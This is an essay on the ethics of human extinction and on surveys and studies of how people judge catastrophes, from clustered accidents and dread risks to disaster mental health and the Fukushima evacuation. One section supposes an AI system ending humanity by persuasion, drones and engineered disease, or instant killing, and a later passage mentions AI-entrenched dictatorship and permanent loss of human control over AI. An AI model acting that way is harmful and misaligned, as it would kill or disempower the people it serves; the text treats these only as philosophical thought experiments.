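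Further-loss theorists can think extinction terrible even when nobody suffers. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, provided that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He did not condemn individuals who chose to stay celibate, because there was no danger that everyone would copy them. He pointed out that an army might break a bridge by marching over it, but we would not say that a single traveller tends to destroy it.

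### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Suppose an AI system convinces everyone, by honest argument, that it is wrong to have children, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. In a second scenario, the AI attacks people with drones and engineered diseases until nobody is left. In a third, it kills everyone in the same instant, without pain or warning.

| View | Everyone chooses childlessness | Violent killing | Instant, painless killing |
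|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, unless the last generations suffer | Extremely bad | Depends on whether death itself is a harm |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because the future is lost | Very bad, with the suffering and deaths added | Very bad, even if death itself is not a harm |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing | A terrible process, followed by a better state | A better state, but perhaps at the cost of 8 billion harms |

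The painless case divides equivalence theorists because it removes every harm except death itself. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to conclude that killing everyone instantly would not be bad at all. This is very hard to believe, and in *A good exit* Handfield gives the usual reply to Epicurus, which is that death harms us when it deprives us of a good life we would otherwise have had, whether or not we are there to notice. If each of 8 billion people would have lived another forty good years, the painless killing would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. A violent killing would add pain and terror to the same loss.

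Warning also has different effects in an extinction than in most disasters. A flood warning saves lives because people can leave. If there is nowhere to go, a warning gives people time to say goodbye, but also time to despair. Their despair may be worse than in a smaller disaster, because they can't take comfort in knowing that others will carry on.

Even voluntary extinction might therefore be bad for the people who live through it. Handfield discusses the philosopher James Lenman's suggestion that the prospect of extinction would feel to a whole generation much as infertility feels to a couple who had hoped for children. Many of our projects, such as a science or a political cause, need later people to carry them on. The last generation might also grow old with no younger people to look after them. All these harms fall on living people, so an equivalence theorist can count them.

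How humanity ends can thus make all the difference to how bad extinction is on an equivalence view, though it may make almost none on a further-loss view. If we count each of Sagan's 500 trillion missing lives as one unit of badness, and suppose that each death in terror is one unit worse than a painless death, the violent killing is only about 0.0016 per cent worse than the painless one. The terror is no less bad on this view, but it is tiny compared with the loss of the future.

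The cause of extinction can still matter a great deal to further-loss theorists, because it affects who comes after us. Greaves thinks that if another intelligent and sentient kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A virus that killed everyone would leave no such successor. An AI that killed everyone might leave billions of flourishing artificial minds, or it might leave machines that feel nothing. The further loss could be small in the first case and enormous in the second, even though the same number of humans would have died. Torres objects to calling the survival of such successors the survival of humanity, and classes people who would welcome being replaced by them as pro-extinctionist.

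### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

How bad extinction would be is a separate question from whether anyone would act wrongly in causing or allowing it. If an unstoppable asteroid killed everyone, that would be extremely bad, but nobody would have acted wrongly. If everyone freely chose not to have children, a further-loss theorist could regret the resulting extinction without thinking that anyone had acted wrongly.

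Finneron-Burns takes up the question of wrongness in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never get to live.
2. Civilisation would end, and reasoning beings would be gone.
3. People alive at the time would die or be in pain.
4. The prospect of the end would traumatise them.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can reject a principle only by objecting on their own behalf. Someone whom a policy would kill or terrify can object in this way, but people who will never exist cannot, and neither can "civilisation", because it is not a person.

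On her account, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it happens. An AI developer who recklessly caused the violent extinction would wrong everyone alive. The painless killing would wrong them too, at least if death gives people a reason to object. But people who freely chose to have no children would do nothing wrong, as long as nobody suffered against their will.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism itself shows that possible people have no claim to exist. If they do have such a claim, even a peaceful extinction might be wrong. A contractualist can answer that a couple who decide against a fifth child do not wrong the child they never have. But those who think possible people have a claim can say that the couple's own interests outweigh it, so the example does not show that there is no claim. Even if Finneron-Burns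 is right that a peaceful extinction need not wrong anyone, that would not refute the further-loss view, because the world might still be much worse for it.

### What can be said against each view

The usual argument for the equivalence view is that Being Extinct harms nobody, because nobody is left to be harmed. But similar reasoning seems to excuse creating miserable people. A policy might bring about a future generation whose lives are full of suffering, but who would not otherwise have existed. The policy has not made any of them worse off than they would have been, so it may seem to harm nobody. Handfield notes that reasons based only on effects on particular people tend to fail to account for this kind of suffering.

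An equivalence theorist can reply that the cases differ because miserable people will exist and suffer, while happy people who never exist miss nothing. This asymmetry is attractive, but if future misery counts against humanity's survival and future happiness doesn't count in its favor, then almost any future looks worse than none. That seems to push the equivalence theorist toward pro-extinctionism. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports antinatalism, the view that people should not have children, but anyone who relies on it still has to explain how to avoid that conclusion.

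Further-loss theorists face a different difficulty. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, because the stars will burn out. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, when this happens. We may want successors to remember us and continue our work, but he treats this as a personal and local concern, like wanting children.

The natural reply is that every person dies too, but it is usually worse to die at twenty than at eighty. This is why Greaves defines the relevant event as premature extinction. A further-loss theorist might say that there is no contradiction in accepting that humanity must end and wanting it to end later.

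The reply depends on what the extra time would contain. In his last years, Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen mentions philosophers who doubt it, partly because of how humans treat animals. If the coming centuries held more misery than happiness, the jump on the graph would become a drop. On most theories, even a good future has limited weight. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for losing that future.

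How humanity ends also affects what future we should imagine it would otherwise have had. Mogensen compares extinction to the death of a young woman who steps in front of a bus. If we imagine that the bus still hit her but she lived a few more weeks with terrible injuries, she seems to have lost very little by dying. If we imagine that the bus missed her, she lost decades. Similarly, a sudden plague might end a thriving civilisation that would otherwise have lasted for ages, while a famine might kill the last of a species already in hopeless decline. The plague would take away a long future, but in the case of the famine, most of the loss would have come earlier, with whatever caused the decline.

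Critics can ask pro-extinctionists why they don't favour killing everyone. Most of them firmly reject this. David Benatar, the best known of them today, thinks human life does more harm than good, but he distinguishes dying out from being killed off and accepts only voluntary extinction. This answer works well as a claim about wrongness, since a person can think an outcome better and still refuse to kill for it, but less well as a claim about badness. If 500 trillion future lives would each be bad on balance, preventing them could outweigh 8 billion early deaths, just as losing 500 trillion good lives could on a further-loss view. A pro-extinctionist who adds up harms in this way needs a separate rule against killing.

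### Is permanence part of the manner or part of the loss?

Unlike nearly every other catastrophe, extinction allows no recovery. Whether a catastrophe can be reversed is part of how it happens, but permanence also makes the total loss larger, so it is not obvious whether permanence is bad in itself or only because we lose more.

Greaves's work on defining existential catastrophe helps to separate the two. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, she favours a definition based on the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She measures the value of humanity's future by how much we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, which leaves out the suffering of Going Extinct.

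One of Greaves's examples is a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing, and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The loss is therefore not strictly irreversible. But if a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictators is worth 0, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 1, which is nearly as bad as if there were no way out. Greaves concludes that the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. She also points out that strict irreversibility may never occur, since there is always some minute chance that a random quantum fluctuation will put everything back as it was, even after extinction.

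In Greaves's other example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in constant torture. They have no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of value is as great as in premature extinction, although it is over within two centuries. Greaves says we might exclude such cases by requiring permanence in the definition, but her reason is practical. A narrower definition would keep attention on the catastrophes that people actually worry about, such as extinction or a lasting dictatorship, which reduce well-being for the whole of the future.

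Neither example gives us a reason to think permanence is bad in itself. The dictatorship is terrible even though it isn't strictly permanent, and so is the torture, which doesn't last. How bad each one is depends on how much value is lost. Permanence matters so much in practice because moderate losses in every century add up to an enormous loss if they never end. The same would apply to a gradual loss of human control over AI, if people could never regain it.

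Knowing that a loss is permanent is a further harm, and we should count it separately. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, though only the dictators' inner circle knows this and everyone else still has hope. In her view, the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, and if people later discover the truth, the discovery is only evidence of it. It might still make them miserable. An equivalence theorist can count that misery along with the other suffering of the living. But only someone who cares about the lost future can say that this dictatorship was already worse than one that people would soon have overthrown, even when the two had lasted equally long.

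Some people may still think that a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one of the same size, perhaps because they value humanity's freedom to correct its mistakes. They could imagine two societies that lose the same total well-being, one in a short disaster and the other through a mild but irreversible decline. If the decline seems worse to them, they are treating permanence as bad in itself. But it is hard to be sure that we are imagining equal totals, because a loss that never ends can easily seem bigger.

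## What surveys and experiments show about people's judgments

Some arguments about catastrophes depend on what most people think. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and extinction. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began to argue that people are catastrophe averse, tolerating everyday hazards but fearing possible catastrophes. Researchers have since tested both claims by asking people to compare imaginary disasters. The results mostly support Parfit's prediction but not the engineers' claim.

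### One large accident or many small ones

The most direct test is to ask people which of two cases with the same death toll is worse. In 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people this question about accidents on the London Underground. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to choose how to spend a safety budget, only 23 per cent chose preventing large accidents.

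This result is typical. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results, published between 1981 and 2012, on how people choose between risks to other people's lives. People preferred the more bunched risk in 13 of them and the less bunched one in three, and the other three were mixed. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are better evidence of attitudes to train crashes than of attitudes to the collapse of a civilisation.

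Many of the studies asked people to choose between a fixed number of deaths and a gamble with the same expected number. Baruch Fischhoff tried this in 1983 with numbers from 100 to 100,000, and each time at least 70 per cent chose the gamble. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent.

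Some of the 13 results are weaker evidence than they look. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders were at risk from a disease and there was too little serum to protect everyone fully. If everyone got the same dose, each person would have a 10 per cent chance of dying. If all the serum went to the 50 northerners, each of them would have a 5 per cent chance of dying and each of the 50 southerners a 15 per cent chance. Both options had an expected death toll of 10, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

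Rheinberger and Treich count the preference for equal doses as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without them, a difference nobody would notice without calculating it. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The participants were probably choosing the option they thought was fairer and had no view about bunched deaths.

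A dislike of singling people out may also explain why one of the exceptions was not replicated. In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1-in-100 chance of death. The gamble has the same expected toll but about a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. One hundred of the 118 participants approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the gamble.

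The other two exceptions involved unusual participants or an unusual hazard. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials to compare a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that kills 10 people with smaller chances of accidents that kill 100 or 1,000. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would find a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths equally bad. The officials were strongly catastrophe averse and would accept the larger accidents only at much lower odds than such a person would. But they were responsible for local safety and may have considered more than the deaths. In a 2012 study of traffic safety, Swedish administrators were also less accepting of large accidents than the public was. About 40 per cent wanted to prevent large accidents, another 40 per cent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

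The remaining exception is Itaoka and colleagues' 2006 finding that people paid more attention to how many would die in a nuclear accident than to how likely the accident was. Rheinberger used a similar method for road accidents and found the opposite. He estimated the power in the formula from the Kaprun example at 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people only about as bad as four and a half accidents that kill one person each. But nuclear and road accidents differ in much more than the number killed at once. For example, drivers have some control over their risk, while a reactor's neighbours have almost none. Aversion to nuclear accidents may therefore be a reaction to their cause.

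People may think separate deaths are worse because they become less sensitive to each further death as the total rises. 1,000 deaths then feel less than ten times as bad as 100, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If numbing explains the results, they reflect a limit on people's feelings and give little reason to think that the thousandth death matters less than the first. Blame may also explain the results. Participants in Rheinberger's study said that planners should answer for a series of small accidents, but attributed rare large ones to chance. That is a sensible reason to blame the planner more for the small accidents, though it doesn't make the deaths worse.

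The choices in these studies are hypothetical, because researchers can't carry out people's choices about deaths. Experiments with money avoid this problem. In one, Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that could hit them alone than against one that would hit everyone together, so they seem to have preferred losing money alongside others. This conflicts with the aversion to collective fates that Linnerooth-Buyer described, although losing money with other people is very different from dying with them.

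### The same deaths in different words

The best-known experiment on choices of this kind shows how much the answers depend on wording. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When Tversky and Kahneman instead described the same programmes by the number who would die, as either 400 deaths for certain or a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

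People appeared catastrophe averse under the "saved" wording and catastrophe accepting under the "die" wording, although the outcomes were the same. James Druckman later tested a version that stated both how many people would be saved and how many would die, and 43 per cent chose the certain programme. Rheinberger and Treich report that this was about midway between his results for the "saved" wording (68 per cent) and the "die" wording (23 per cent).

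People's answers also depend on which death tolls they have in mind. Olivola and Sagara changed their participants' choices in the disease problem by first showing them different sets of events and the death toll of each. Someone who has just read about many large disasters may judge 600 deaths differently from someone who has read only about small ones. Neither effect seems to reflect a considered view about whether deaths are worse when they are bunched together.

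### How people react after a disaster

In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) studied how people react when a simulated disaster hits them, rather than how they choose once after reading about a risk. They combined seven experiments in which a total of 841 students each chose a house 400 times in a computer game. The students earned points in every round without a disaster and lost a large number if one hit their house.

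The game had a safe village and two risky ones. In one risky village, a disaster happened about once in 100 rounds and hit 90 of the 100 houses. In the other, disasters happened about once in 10 rounds and hit nine houses. Each house in both risky villages therefore had a 0.9 per cent chance of damage per round, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

When a disaster first hit their own house, 52 per cent of students in the village with rare, large disasters moved to another village, compared with 28 per cent in the village with frequent, small ones. Students in both villages had lost about the same number of points, so the stronger reaction came from the scale of the disaster around them.

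But the reaction did not last. Over the whole game, students chose the two risky villages almost equally often (30 and 29 per cent of the time when the damage was moderate, 23 and 25 per cent when it was severe). Their own losses affected them much more than other people's did. After a large disaster hit their house, the share of students who moved house rose by 53 percentage points. When it hit their neighbours but missed them, the share rose by only 14 points, and disasters in other villages had no clear effect. The neighbours were only squares on a map, so the experiment did not measure how much real survivors would care about the people around them.

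These results help reconcile the surveys with the common belief that people fear large disasters most. A large disaster can alarm people more at the time, even if they don't judge it to be worse than many small ones when they compare them calmly.

### Some causes of death frighten people more

People's judgments seem to depend more consistently on how victims die than on how many die together. In *Dread risks* (2006), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues measured how much more people fear some causes of sudden death than others. They used "dread" to cover everything about a cause of death except its probability, including pain, lack of control and who is to blame.

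The difficulty was to separate dread from probability. The 157 participants, from Newcastle, Norwich and Edinburgh, met in small groups and first compared risks without knowing what caused them. They might have to choose, for example, between adding 10 in 50 million to their yearly risk of "Accident A" or to that of "Accident B". The researchers then raised the risk increase that each person had chosen until that person preferred the other one. Later, the participants answered the same questions with the causes named. Chilton and colleagues took any change in a person's answers as a measure of dread:

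relative dread of B = (increase in A ÷ increase in B, causes named) ÷ (increase in A ÷ increase in B, causes unnamed)

Suppose someone at first finds an extra risk of 10 in 50 million equally bad from either accident. After learning the causes, she would accept an extra risk of 20 in 50 million from accident A to avoid an extra 10 in 50 million from accident B. The ratio of the increases she finds equally bad, A's to B's, has risen from 1 to 2, so she dreads B twice as much as A.

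Most participants (112 of the 145 who gave usable answers) instead tried to bring the two risks closer to the same level. If A started at 400 in 50 million and B at 10, such a person might accept an extra 400 from B before preferring an extra 10 from A. With the causes named, she might accept only an extra 200 from B. This is an odd way to compare risks, since an extra 400 is forty times as likely to kill her as an extra 10. But if she used the same method both times, its effect cancels out, and the formula still gives a relative dread of 2.

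| Cause of death | Dread (pedestrian accident = 1) | Average yearly risk, per 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at home | 0.81 | 2,000 |
| Pedestrian accident | 1.00 | 800 |
| Car accident | 1.40 and 1.67 (two groups) | 1,400 |
| Domestic fire | 1.45 | 400 |
| Accident at a hazardous plant | 1.53 | 250 |
| Drowning | 1.88 | 100 |
| Fire in a public place | 5.80 | 30 |
| Rail accident | 8.65 | 40 |

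Murder was the most dreaded cause. The exact figures are uncertain because a few people gave extreme answers. The figure of 8.65 for rail accidents is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of such answers. The median was 3.1, while the ordinary average was over 14,000.

Helplessness, or the thought that someone else is responsible, fits the whole pattern better than a fear of many deaths at once. That fear could explain the high figures for rail accidents and fires in public places, but not the high figure for murder, since murderers usually kill one person at a time. An accident at a hazardous plant can also kill many people, yet participants dreaded it little more than a fire at home.

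Dread does not necessarily make people willing to pay more for safety. The most dreaded accidents were also among the rarest, and people tend to pay less to reduce a risk that is already low. In an earlier survey, people put a lower value on preventing deaths in rail accidents and public fires than on preventing road deaths. In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a 2007 report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues therefore favoured using the same sum, £1.38 million in 2004 prices, for every death from the causes in the dread study. That may be a good rule for a regulator, but it doesn't mean that these deaths are equally bad, because a person may pay little to avoid a terrible death that is very unlikely to happen to them.

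The same report includes a study that asked people to decide as citizens, on behalf of others. Participants cared most about the victims' age, who was to blame, and whether the victims had suffered for years before dying. They gave clear priority to preventing the deaths of rail passengers over those of car drivers, but the questions described the drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths. When the researchers changed the assumption about blame in their statistical model, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a road death, so most of the priority given to rail passengers came from judgments about blame.

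In a nationally representative American survey that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2009, people valued preventing deaths from terrorist attacks almost twice as highly as preventing deaths from natural disasters. According to Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi works, they valued preventing terrorism deaths about as highly as preventing traffic deaths, although traffic is a much greater danger to most of them. Viscusi's explanations include dread and people's inability to choose to avoid terrorism. He also found that people had less sympathy for disaster victims because they suspected that some had taken more risks, expecting insurance to cover their losses. Respondents with this suspicion may have placed less value on preventing disaster deaths without thinking that a hurricane is a less terrible way to die.

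*Risk-Risk Tradeoffs for Mass Shootings and International Terrorism* (2021) found that respondents valued preventing deaths in mass shootings more than preventing deaths from international terrorism. Both kinds of attack are deliberate and sudden, so neither intention nor speed alone can account for the difference.

### How people judge human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, as most did, then said which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80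 per cent or the difference between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants answered one of four altered versions. The figures are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80 or 100 per cent of people | 23 | 19 |
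| It kills 80 or 100 per cent of zebras | 44 | 35 |
| It makes 80 or 100 per cent of people sterile | 47 | 29 |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77 | 67 |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction, but that reaction is easy to change. About twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the United States, the increase was only ten percentage points and narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). We can be much less confident about this American result than about the effects of the reminder or the utopia, which were large in both countries.

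The sterilisation result concerns how people compare two differences in badness, so it does not show that they think a peaceful extinction is worse than a violent one. Let H be the harm of killing everyone now and F the loss of humanity's future, and assume that humanity is sure to recover if 80 per cent of people die. The difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead is 0.8H, and the difference between 80 and 100 per cent dead is 0.2H + F. Extinction is uniquely bad only if the second difference is larger, which requires F to be greater than 0.6H.

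Someone for whom F is 0.4H cares a good deal about the future, but does not find extinction by killing uniquely bad, because the first difference (0.8H) is greater than the second (0.6H). If she thinks sterilisation does a quarter as much harm as killing, the two differences become 0.2H and 0.45H, and she does find extinction by sterilisation uniquely bad. Yet she still thinks extinction by killing is more than twice as bad overall as extinction by sterilisation (1.4H against 0.65H). She values the future the same in both cases, but replacing killing with sterilisation removes most of the harm that extinction shares with the smaller catastrophe.

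*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that people considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought both would be bad. In its survey of 251 Americans in March 2024, 66 per cent said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 7 per cent that it would be good and 27 per cent that it would be neither. Pain is therefore not most people's only objection to extinction.

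This does not make most people further-loss theorists, since an equivalence theorist can also think that painless killing is terrible. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another group of Americans why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, along with the pain of those who die. It is hard to explain why they would endorse the first two if they thought only the people alive at the time mattered.

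The utopia version produced the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants read about a wonderful future, and were also told that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In the basic version, they had to guess whether the survivors would recover, and Parfit's comparison depends on whether they do. Some of the increase may therefore come from the assurance of recovery rather than from how good the future would be.

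Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause. This group answered very differently from the general public. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 95 per cent in the utopia version. This group may have thought about the question more carefully, or people who already held this view may have been more likely to take up the cause. Members of the public who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but that is weak evidence that the view is correct.

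### What these judgments can tell us about severity

Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks and found a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual death tolls, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes it hard to dismiss the results above as ignorance of how many people different dangers kill. But people's beliefs about the tolls explained relatively little of what they wanted the government to do. Their priorities depended more on which victims they thought deserved protection and whether they thought the government should be involved.

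That makes it risky to infer how bad people think a catastrophe is from how much they want to spend on preventing it. Someone may think deaths from smoking are as bad as deaths from terrorism but want the government to act only against terrorism. Another problem, according to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, is that people who concentrate on how bad an outcome would be may react much the same way to two risks even if one is 20 times as likely. They may then support drastic measures against a very unlikely disaster without thinking it would be worse than a common one.

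Views about extinction show that priorities can be only loosely connected to severity. In a 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". In the 2024 survey, Americans ranked it sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare and law and order. To try to change people's priorities, the researchers asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about extinction. Asking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did.

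People's judgments are most useful as evidence on whether the way a catastrophe happens matters in itself, because no measurement could settle that question. Even there, we should give more weight to views that people keep when the question is reworded. The preference for a sure number of deaths over a gamble clearly changes with the wording. The view that a painful extinction is worse than a painless one would probably stay the same, since nearly every moral theory supports it. It is less clear whether deaths are worse when they are bunched together, but the surveys give little support to that idea.

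People's judgments are much weaker evidence about what happens after a disaster. The Londoners who considered separate accidents worse were not predicting how long the Underground would take to reopen, and the participants in the extinction studies had no special knowledge of whether a fifth of humanity could rebuild.

Fear can add to a catastrophe's death toll. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying and some drove instead, which is more dangerous. The psychologist Gigerenzer analysed road deaths over the following three months and estimated that more people died because of this choice than had died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. A less frightening disaster that killed as many people on the day might have led to fewer road deaths afterwards.

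## Disasters with similar death tolls and different aftermaths

The extra road deaths after 11 September show that a disaster can go on killing people after the event is over. Disaster records can help show whether some kinds of disaster do this more than others. Ideally, researchers would compare disasters that killed the same number of people in similar places and differed only in one respect, such as cause or speed. But disasters do not strike at random, and the large reviews do not match them by death toll, so researchers have to adjust for other differences or compare people who went through the same event.

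### Natural disasters, accidents and attacks

Most research comparing disasters by cause concerns survivors' mental health. Norris, Friedman and colleagues (2002), in *60,000 Disaster Victims Speak*, combined two decades of studies covering 61,396 people in 160 samples. They scored each sample from 1 (minimal or passing effects) to 4 (more than half the people had serious psychological problems), and treated 3 and 4 as severe. Effects were severe in 67 per cent of the samples from mass violence, such as bombings and shootings, compared with 39 per cent for technological disasters, such as plane crashes, and 34 per cent for natural disasters.

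Only 18 of the samples came from mass violence. Thirteen of those were American, and American samples generally showed the least harm, so location cannot explain the high figure for violence. Location does distort the comparison between natural and technological disasters, because the worst natural disasters happened in poor countries and very few technological disasters did. When Norris and colleagues averaged the scores for each event, technological disasters in developed countries scored 2.5. Natural disasters scored 2.1 in developed countries and 3.0 in developing ones. The difference between developed and developing countries was therefore about twice as large as the difference between the two types of disaster.

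More recent work casts doubt on whether the cause of a disaster affects mental health afterwards. In *The long-term mental health impact of disasters*, Dückers, Stroebe and colleagues (2026) pooled 71 studies that followed a total of 137,004 people over time. On average, 22.1 per cent had a current or recent mental health problem. They found no difference between natural and human-made disasters, or between categories such as earthquakes, floods and terrorist attacks, after adjusting for factors such as national income and time since the disaster. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 11 to 40 per cent, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

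Other comparisons look at post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a terrible event and stay on guard long afterwards. *Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) prevalence* (Schincariol, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier reviews of many kinds of trauma, including illness and assault. *Work-related posttraumatic stress disorder in paramedics* used disaster survivors as a comparison group. *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* (Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues, 2017) used interviews with 68,894 people in 24 countries. Interviewers asked people about a randomly chosen trauma as well as their worst one, since asking only about the worst would make PTSD look more common than it is.

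| Comparison | Natural or unintended | Human-caused or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues: samples with severe effects | 34% | 39% (technological), 67% (mass violence) |
| Schincariol and colleagues: PTSD after any trauma | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| *Work-related posttraumatic stress disorder in paramedics*: PTSD within 12 months | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| Kessler and colleagues: PTSD after one disaster | 0.3% | 2.9% |

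The differences in the two middle rows are in opposite directions, and both are small enough to be due to chance. The rates in the bottom row are much lower, probably because the surveys include anyone who has ever been through a disaster, even a mild one, while most disaster researchers study places that were badly hit.

Kessler and colleagues found the largest relative difference in PTSD risk between natural and human-made disasters. Symptoms also lasted longer after human-made disasters, at an average of 41 months against 13 for natural ones. Multiplying risk by duration gives about 39 months of symptoms per 1,000 experiences of a natural disaster and about 1,200 months per 1,000 experiences of a human-made one. But the durations come from only 31 and 22 cases. The surveys also counted exposure to toxic chemicals separately from human-made disasters, and it led to PTSD only 0.1 per cent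 of the time, so human causes do not always do more psychological harm.

A better test is to study several disasters in the same way and account for who the survivors were and what happened to them. North, Oliver and Pandya (2012) did this with 811 survivors of ten disasters in *Examining a comprehensive model of disaster-related posttraumatic stress disorder*. According to Psychiatric News, they found that PTSD was "not independently associated with disaster type" once they controlled for the survivors' characteristics before the disaster and the details of their exposure.

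Researchers should remove the effect of any greater vulnerability that people had before a shooting, because the shooting did not cause it. But if a shooting leaves more survivors who saw someone die than a flood does, that is one of the ways the shooting does harm, and adjusting for it hides part of the difference between the two. The adjusted result is therefore evidence that the cause of a disaster has little effect apart from what people go through. Attacks could still be worse for survivors overall because they put more people through terrible experiences.

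The aftermath of a disaster depends partly on what people go through. *Post-traumatic stress disorder associated with natural and human-made disasters* links PTSD to the death or serious injury of someone close, to being forced from home and to earlier hardship or mental illness. In the second part of *60,000 Disaster Victims Speak*, Norris, Friedman and Watson (2002) recommend early help after disasters that involve heavy property damage, lasting money problems, or many injuries and deaths, and after those caused on purpose. All of these features except intent can occur in any kind of disaster.

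PTSD rates vary greatly even among earthquakes. *Psychological impact of the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquakes* puts the rate of probable PTSD among Turkish survivors at about 41 per cent. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, the rate was 13 per cent in a sample of mostly well-educated, well-off people from the worst-damaged area. The Turkish earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people and the Californian one about 60, so the gap reflects scale and wealth as well as differences in how researchers measured PTSD. A comparison of "natural" with "human-made" disasters averages over these differences.

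*Children's Coping in Disasters* argues that human-caused disasters do harm for longer than natural ones, partly because they destroy people's trust in the systems that were supposed to protect them, as when the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina. This is plausible, but few studies last long enough to test it. Dückers and colleagues found a second peak in mental health problems about ten years after disasters, but they also found few good studies that measured beyond four years.

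### The evacuation of Fukushima

The response to a disaster can kill more people than the hazard they are trying to escape. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The next day, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Hospitals had no plan for a release of radiation on this scale. In a talk summarised in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano reported that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the evacuation and 17 more within three months.

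Some nursing homes outside the 20-kilometre zone also moved their residents. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* cites research on five homes between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant. Of the 328 residents who left, 75 (23 per cent) had died by the end of the year.

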